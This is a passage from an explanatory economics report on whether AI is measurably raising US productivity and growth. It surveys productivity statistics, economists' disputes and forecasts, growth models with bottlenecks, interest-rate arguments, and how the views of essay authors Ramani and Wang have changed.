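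Growth in GDP per person was almost certainly below the threshold in 2026 too. Nonfarm businesses produce about three-quarters of GDP, and their output grew by 2.5 percent in the year to the second quarter. Even with no population growth, the rest of the economy, including government and nonprofits, would have had to grow by about 4.6 percent for GDP per person to rise by 3 percent.

Productivity has still grown faster than it did before the pandemic, by 2.1 percent a year since the end of 2019 compared with 1.5 percent a year from 2007 to 2019. But 2.1 percent is also the average since 1947.

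Productivity growth in manufacturing also rose between those two periods, but only from 0.1 to 0.5 percent a year. In mid-2026 output per hour in US factories was about the same as in 2017, while in nonfarm business as a whole it was 20 percent higher. The Bureau measures the two somewhat differently, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The gap fits Ramani and Wang's view that growth could not greatly accelerate without progress in handling the physical world.

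One official measure, workers' share of business output, has fallen in a way consistent with Trammell and Korinek's definition of transformative AI. The share was 52.9 percent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. However, it had been falling for two decades before ChatGPT, so AI can't be the whole explanation.

### The February 2026 dispute

In February 2026 economists disagreed publicly over whether AI had begun to lift productivity. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, wrote that "AI is everywhere except in the incoming macroeconomic data". Ma (2026) reports in *AI is everywhere except in the data* that Slok found no sign of AI in employment, productivity or inflation, or in the profit margins or expected earnings of large companies outside the seven technology giants. Competition has pushed the price of language models toward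 zero, so if AI is creating much value, most of it should show up at the companies that use the models.

Erik Brynjolfsson, the Stanford economist who co-wrote the customer-support study, argued in the Financial Times that a productivity take-off was now visible. He based this on a revision to the jobs figures, according to *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026). The Bureau of Labor Statistics had just cut its count of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, while forecasters' running estimates put fourth-quarter GDP growth at 3.7 percent. Fewer workers producing the same output would mean more output per worker. Brynjolfsson estimated that productivity had grown by about 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly double the 1.4 percent average of the previous decade. He added that it would take several more periods of strong growth to confirm a trend.

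Later data supported him less. The missing 403,000 jobs are only about a quarter of one percent of US employment, so the revision could not raise productivity by much more than that. In March the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) lowered its figures for hours worked and raised those for productivity. But business output in the fourth quarter turned out to have grown at a rate of only 1.3 percent, and by August the Bureau had cut its estimate of productivity growth in that quarter from 2.8 percent to 1.6 percent. Its estimate for 2025 as a whole is now 2.1 percent, or 2.5 percent from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025.

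Brynjolfsson's baseline is also doubtful. On the Bureau's index, productivity rose 17.8 percent from 2017 to 2025, or 2.1 percent a year, and by that measure growth in 2025 was average.

Slok therefore described the data better, but data this noisy could easily hide a modest effect. The Bureau first estimated productivity growth in the first quarter of 2026 at 0.8 percent, cut the estimate to 0.3 percent in June (Quartz, 2026), and had raised it back to 0.8 percent by August. Each revision was as large as the annual effect that Bick, Blandin and Deming's estimate implies.

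### The J-curve

Brynjolfsson also argued that weak productivity figures might precede strong ones. To use a technology as general as AI, firms must retrain staff, clean up their data and redesign how they work, and statisticians mostly don't count this effort as investment. Suppose a firm with 100 workers moves five of them from serving customers to redesigning its processes. Measured output per hour falls by 5 percent, even though the five are doing valuable work. If they later return to their old jobs and the new processes raise output to 10 percent above its original level, measured productivity jumps by almost 16 percent. This dip and rise give the J-curve its name, and Brynjolfsson read the 2025 figures as the start of the rise.

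Slok's response to the idea was "Maybe not". Any run of poor figures is compatible with a J-curve if there is no date for the upturn, so the argument needs some limit on how much it can explain. If true growth were 4 percent and measured growth 2 percent, unmeasured investment would have to increase by another 2 percent of GDP every year, or about $600 billion. By the third year, firms would be devoting 6 percent of GDP to it, which is hard to reconcile with executives using AI for 1.5 hours a week. A J-curve could plausibly hide a few tenths of a percentage point of growth, but not transformative growth.

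The theory is also consistent with the essay. Ramani and Wang wrote that technologies matter only as far as institutions allow society to reorganize around them. Brynjolfsson describes the same reorganization as an investment, and is more confident than they are that it will bring gains soon.

### Building data centers

Some of AI's contribution to GDP comes from building data centers. *AI and the global economy* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) estimates that US spending on data centers, the equipment inside them and factories for computer hardware has climbed to 0.8 percent of GDP. The effect on growth depends on how much this spending increases. A rise from 0.4 to 0.8 percent of GDP within a year would add 0.4 points to that year's growth, but holding steady at 0.8 percent afterwards would add almost nothing.

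Imports shrink the contribution further. When a company buys a $1 million server from Taiwan, investment rises by $1 million, but so do imports, which statisticians subtract, so US GDP does not change. Only work done in America, such as construction, wiring and chip design, adds to US GDP.

The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated, without subtracting imports, that information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92 percent of US GDP growth in the first half of 2025. Goldman Sachs's chief economist, Jan Hatzius, said early in 2026 that AI investment had contributed almost nothing to growth in 2025, largely because so much of the equipment was imported. The two figures cover different periods and categories, but Hatzius's is closer to what GDP measures. AI also supports demand through the stock market. Aldasoro and colleagues report that AI companies' share of US market value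 rose from 24 to 40 percent between 2022 and 2025, and people who own those shares feel richer and spend more.

The new computers also add to labor productivity by giving workers more capital, but the direct effect is small. If investment worth 0.8 percent of GDP earns an ordinary return of about 10 percent a year, it raises annual output by less than 0.1 percent. Any larger gain has to come from total factor productivity.

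The clearest sign of that so far comes from the technology industry. Stephen Brown of Capital Economics, whom Ma quotes, pointed out that output in information and communication technology rose in the third quarter of 2025 while employment there fell. Brown concluded that AI was already contributing a lot to productivity growth. Earlier job cuts in the industry had other causes, including overhiring during the pandemic, but Brown noted that the cuts continued after business was booming again.

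Evidence from other countries is weaker. Aldasoro and colleagues find that countries better prepared for AI in 2023 had faster labor productivity growth over the next two years. But their preparedness index measures the capacity to adopt and benefit from AI rather than its actual use, and countries with that capacity may have grown faster for other reasons.

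## How have forecasters, markets and the authors changed their expectations?

Most institutions still forecast that AI will add roughly 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points a year to growth, about the same as in 2023. Prominent economists now also model growth of 15 percent a year by 2030, but bond markets show no clear sign that investors expect growth that fast. Wang has become much more confident about what AI will be able to do, while Ramani was still stressing in 2025 how slowly technology spreads.

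### Two early forecasts

Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani of Goldman Sachs published the best-known early estimate of AI's effect on productivity growth in March 2023, three months before the essay. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, report it as roughly 1.5 percentage points of extra labor productivity growth a year. The World Bank's *How much will AI affect global growth?* (2026) reports it as about 1 point. The two figures are consistent if the lower one refers to total factor productivity, because firms also buy more machines when workers become more efficient. If capital per hour ends up growing as fast as output per hour, each point of total factor productivity growth brings 1.5 points of labor productivity growth.

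Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) arrived at a figure more than ten times smaller. He multiplied the share of tasks that AI affects by the average saving on each. AI could help with about 20 percent of US work tasks, weighted by wages, and Acemoglu assumed that using it would pay off within ten years for 23 percent of those, or 4.6 percent of all tasks. Early experiments suggested that AI cut labor costs on such tasks by about 27 percent. Since labor is only part of the cost, the total saving is about 15.4 percent. Multiplying the two shares gives a productivity gain of 0.71 percent over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. He then lowered the total to less than 0.55 percent, because the experiments had covered easy tasks and he expected later ones to be harder.

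An optimist has to change the share of tasks. Even if AI did Acemoglu's 4.6 percent for nothing, productivity would rise by less than half a point a year. To reach Goldman Sachs's figure, AI would have to save, for example, a third of the cost of 30 percent of all tasks. A skeptic would lower the saving instead, on the grounds that checking and correcting AI's work takes time. The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel disputed some of Acemoglu's inputs and got 0.7 points a year, according to Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*

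The share of tasks now looks like the weaker of Acemoglu's two assumptions, because AI use seems to have reached the level he expected for the mid-2030s within about a year. In August 2025, American workers were spending 5.7 percent of their hours using generative AI, and they reported that it saved 1.6 percent of all hours. Without AI, the same work would have taken about 7.3 percent of their hours, so the saving was around 22 percent, a little below the 27 percent Acemoglu assumed. However, hours are not the same as his share of tasks, and people judge their own time savings badly.

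### The forecasts of 2026

The OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, forecasts that AI will add 0.2 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labor productivity growth in seven economies over the next decade, according to Conversable Economist. The OECD's economists combine the gain per task, the share of each sector's tasks that AI can help with, and how fast firms adopt it. With slow adoption, the gain is 0.2 to 0.4 points. Reaching 1.3 points would require AI to spread as fast as mobile phones did and to become more capable. Labor productivity in the G7 countries grew by 0.6 percent a year from 2014 to 2023, so even the middle of the range would be a large improvement.

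In June, the World Bank published three scenarios for global total factor productivity, which it expects to grow by about 0.8 percent a year without AI. AI adds 0.6 percentage points a year in one scenario, the midpoint of published estimates, and 1 point in another. In the third, which the bank calls transformative, productivity grows by 2.7 percent a year, matching economies' best past decade. World growth in the 2030s would then be the fastest since the 1970s, but still far slower than explosive growth. The bank regards its scenarios as upper bounds because they assume that poor countries gain as much from AI as rich ones.

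Korinek and colleagues wrote their September paper for the Anthropic Institute. Its parent company, Anthropic, profits if customers and investors expect AI to transform the economy. The researchers say the views are their own, and they used Anthropic's Claude as a research and writing assistant. Charles Jones, whose work on bottlenecks supports much of Ramani and Wang's case, is a co-author.

In Korinek and colleagues' modest scenario, US GDP is 1.6 percent higher in 2030 than it would be without AI. It is 8.3 percent higher in their substantial scenario and 32 percent higher in their extreme one. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and GDP grows by 15 percent that year. Workers' share of national income falls from 60 percent today to 45 percent, and almost a fifth of workers in cognitive occupations are unemployed. Korinek and colleagues attach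 no probabilities to the scenarios, so the 15 percent is not a forecast. They also asked 10,980 American adults what AI would be able to do, how widely people would use it and how much it would help. When they put the median answers into the model, the result was close to the substantial scenario.

The table gives each estimate as extra growth per year. It spreads the gain estimated by Korinek and colleagues evenly over four years, although nearly all of it comes after 2027.

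| Forecast | What it measures | Extra growth from AI, in percentage points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | US labor productivity | about 1.5 |
| Acemoglu, 2024 | US total factor productivity | about 0.07 |
| OECD, 2026 | Labor productivity in seven economies | 0.2 to 1.3 |
| World Bank, 2026 | World total factor productivity | 0.6, 1.0 or 1.9 |
| Korinek and colleagues, 2026 | US GDP | 0.4, 2.0 or 7.2 |

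The middle of the range has not clearly risen. The World Bank's midpoint of 0.6 points corresponds to about 0.9 points of labor productivity, which is less than Goldman Sachs expected in 2023, and Korinek and colleagues match their substantial scenario to forecasts that banks and consultancies made that year. The very high figures also have precedents. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* cites earlier scenarios by Anton Korinek in which GDP grows by up to 18 percent a year. More recently, a leading theorist of weak links has put his name to such a scenario, with a date only four years away.

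Passing the 3 percent threshold does not require an extreme scenario. If AI's gains add to the usual growth of 2 percent a year, Goldman Sachs's forecast would have been high enough in 2023, and the top of the OECD's range would be high enough now.

### How much do weak links slow growth?

Jones and Tonetti ask how fast growth could accelerate when every task is essential. Their answer depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how well more of one task's output can make up for a shortage of another's. If AI provides an unlimited supply of the tasks that make up a share s of GDP, output is multiplied by (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)). They set σ at 0.3. Software is about 2 percent of GDP, so unlimited software would raise output by less than 1 percent. Unlimited cognitive labor, which they take to be a third of GDP, would raise it by just under a fifth.

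They also simulate machines taking over more and more tasks, including research tasks. Automation produces ideas, which make further automation possible. If machines keep improving at their historical rate, growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and income in 2060 is 13 percent higher than on the old trend. For about 75 years, the results look almost the same whether or not people will always have to do some of the tasks.

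In the faster case, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as those in the computer industry have. Growth starts at 4.2 percent, passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. These figures come from a March draft and have since changed. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) reports that in a later version, growth in the fastest case reaches 13 percent by 2040. The blogger expects at least 30 percent by then, believing automation will happen sooner than Jones and Tonetti assume.

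So weak links do not always keep growth ordinary. The historical estimates behind the slow-growth case are also shaky. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to identify which tasks firms had automated since 1950, and they call the measurement "heroic". In their main estimate, machines in private business have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If the true rate of automation was half ChatGPT's figure, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

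*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) argues that the model also leaves out much of what is distinctive about AI. In the model, new ideas improve all tasks in a fixed pattern, while real companies would aim their research at the bottlenecks. The model does not separate ideas about AI from other ideas, so AI cannot improve itself faster than the rest of the economy improves. It also has no digital workers, whose numbers could grow much faster than the human population.

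Digital workers are central to Epoch AI's model, GATE, in which investment buys computing power, computing power does more of the work, and the extra output pays for more investment. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) report that growth in GATE's simulations can exceed 20 percent a year once AI can do 30 percent of all tasks, and that explosive growth requires AI to be able to do 50 to 70 percent of them.

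To slow growth in the model, Potlogea and Ho then assumed that AI companies capture only part of the value of their research, that investors are unsure how much AI can automate, and that displaced workers never move to other tasks. With all three assumptions, the model's world economy still grew by 12 percent a year when AI could do 40 percent of tasks, and growth became explosive around full automation.

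The two models' results differ partly because they assume different elasticities. GATE's default is equivalent to a σ of about 0.6. In Jones and Tonetti's formula, that value would make unlimited cognitive labor raise output by almost 90 percent instead of just under 20 percent. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5 and note that estimates range from below one to above one, so the right value remains uncertain. But Potlogea and Ho found that GATE usually still produced a large acceleration with much tighter bottlenecks, so the speed at which AI labor accumulates matters too.

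GATE is a weak test of Ramani and Wang's thesis because it does not explicitly model robotics or the slow spread of technology through firms, the obstacles they stressed most. Its default run also implied that the world should invest $25 trillion in AI in 2025 and that growth would reach 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves consider extremely unlikely. They conclude that nobody should be confident either that explosive growth will come or that it can't. The simulations are still a real problem for the view that explosive growth is impossible, since bottlenecks that economists often cite slowed growth less than the modelers had expected.

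### What interest rates can reveal

*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) sets out the theory behind Ramani and Wang's argument from low interest rates. Someone who expects to be ten times richer in 20 years has little reason to save, because an extra $1,000 will matter much less to her then than it does now. People who don't expect to live long enough to spend their savings also have little reason to save. In either case, borrowers have to offer higher real rates to attract savings.

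In the simplest version, the real interest rate is the sum of people's impatience, the yearly risk of extinction, and expected growth multiplied by a number that reflects how quickly extra income loses its value. If that number is one and everybody becomes certain that growth will rise from 2 to 10 percent, real rates rise by 8 percentage points. Chow and colleagues argued in their original forum post that low real rates at maturities of 30 to 50 years meant either that transformative AI was unlikely within that time or that markets were badly wrong.

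Low rates in 2023 were good evidence that few investors confidently expected transformative AI, but they were compatible with the odds that Davidson gave for explosive growth. If investors were sure that growth would be 10 points higher during the last ten of the next 30 years, the 30-year real rate would rise by about 3.3 points. If they gave this a one-in-ten chance, the rate would rise by only about 0.2 points, too little to distinguish from the other influences on bond prices.

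Real rates have risen since then. Inflation-protected 30-year US Treasury bonds yielded about 1.6 percent in mid-2023 and about 2.5 percent at the end of 2025. Heavy government borrowing or the Federal Reserve's decision to shrink its bond holdings could explain the increase. Companies are also borrowing to build data centers, which pushes rates up even if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. In March 2026 Basil Halperin, one of the economists behind the market argument, was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations were not yet showing up in interest rates, according to Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026).

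A study summarized in Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) removes some of these other influences by examining US bond yields around major model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. In the standard theory, this could mean investors lowered their growth expectations after seeing the new models.

But the standard theory may be wrong about AI. An abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes a model with different kinds of households, in which AI raises growth from 2 to 11 percent, yet the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. A worker who expects a machine to take her job doesn't expect to get rich with the rest of the economy, so she saves as much as she can and wants the safest assets.

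Maresca (2025) finds the opposite in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*. In the model, if households expect AI labor to go to those who are already wealthy when it arrives, interest rates rise substantially beforehand. Reasonable models differ even on the direction of the effect, so interest rates support the essay much less than they seemed to in 2023.

### Ramani on diffusion

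In early 2025 Sun interviewed Ramani in *builders vs. prigs (ft. arjun ramani)*, the first episode of her podcast. He said people had learned that "the fast takeoff scenarios are not likely to happen", despite talk of AI systems that could replace remote workers, but added that the course of AI progress was uncertain. METR later found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, which makes his judgment about fast takeoff look less secure.

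Ramani's main criticism of people who campaign for faster progress was that they care too much about invention and too little about diffusion. He said Britain is at the frontier in biotechnology and AI, but technology spreads poorly outside London. Technology spreads better with education and enough competition for good firms to displace bad ones. His view came partly from his time as a reporter in India, which the Paul & Daisy Soros Fellowships says gave him a much deeper appreciation of the social and institutional barriers to new technology.

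In the interview, Ramani also described a research idea that makes the essay's argument more encouraging for workers. AI is already superhuman at some things and much worse than people at others. The essay treated these gaps as bottlenecks, while in the interview Ramani compared them to differences between trading partners. If AI can analyze 1,000 contracts in an hour but cannot win a client's trust, a lawyer gains by leaving the analysis to AI and spending more time with clients. A machine identical to a person but free to run would compete with her instead. Ramani thought AI that is good at what people are bad at would produce the most growth, because it would create new tasks and industries. This is consistent with the essay, since the lawyer's hours with clients still limit how many cases she can take.

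### Wang's change of mind

Wang has changed his mind more. In his *2024 letter*, one of his annual essays on AI, he wrote that researchers need a test that gives a clear score quickly to tell whether a model has improved, and that once they have one, they nearly always find a way to raise the score. He concluded that "we will achieve every evaluation we can state". The goals he now thought AI would almost surely reach very soon included proofs of unproven theorems and robots with dexterous hands, which he had previously been unsure he would live to see.

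In 2023 Wang and Ramani presented dexterity as a serious obstacle and warned that training text might run out. By the end of 2024 Wang considered reports of a data shortage "greatly exaggerated". His prediction about theorems came true within two years, but his prediction about robots has not, although engineers can also test a dexterous hand.

In the letter, Wang also expected AI to "fall short on every capability we struggle to state". Researchers can test how well a program runs a standard experiment, but they can't easily write a test for the insight that made the experiment worth running. He expected similar trouble with writing a classic novel, because readers take years to recognize one, and with making courts fairer, because people disagree about what justice requires. This is close to the essay's argument about tacit knowledge.

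By 2026 Wang was willing to talk about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as broadly capable as a person. He had once thought it would not arrive in his lifetime but now expected it to, according to Dialectic's *AI's Reluctant Believer*, a summary of a podcast interview. In his 2025 letter, he had argued that it would be stranger for AI progress to slow down than to continue. He still worried more about people misusing AI than about machines escaping control, much as in the essay.

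This doesn't mean Wang must expect fast growth, since a person can expect AGI within a few decades and still think law, construction and habit will spread its effects over many years. In the interview, Wang is still cautious about work, saying that when a tool takes over the parts of a job that people can specify, the job shifts toward what is left, such as judgment and purpose.
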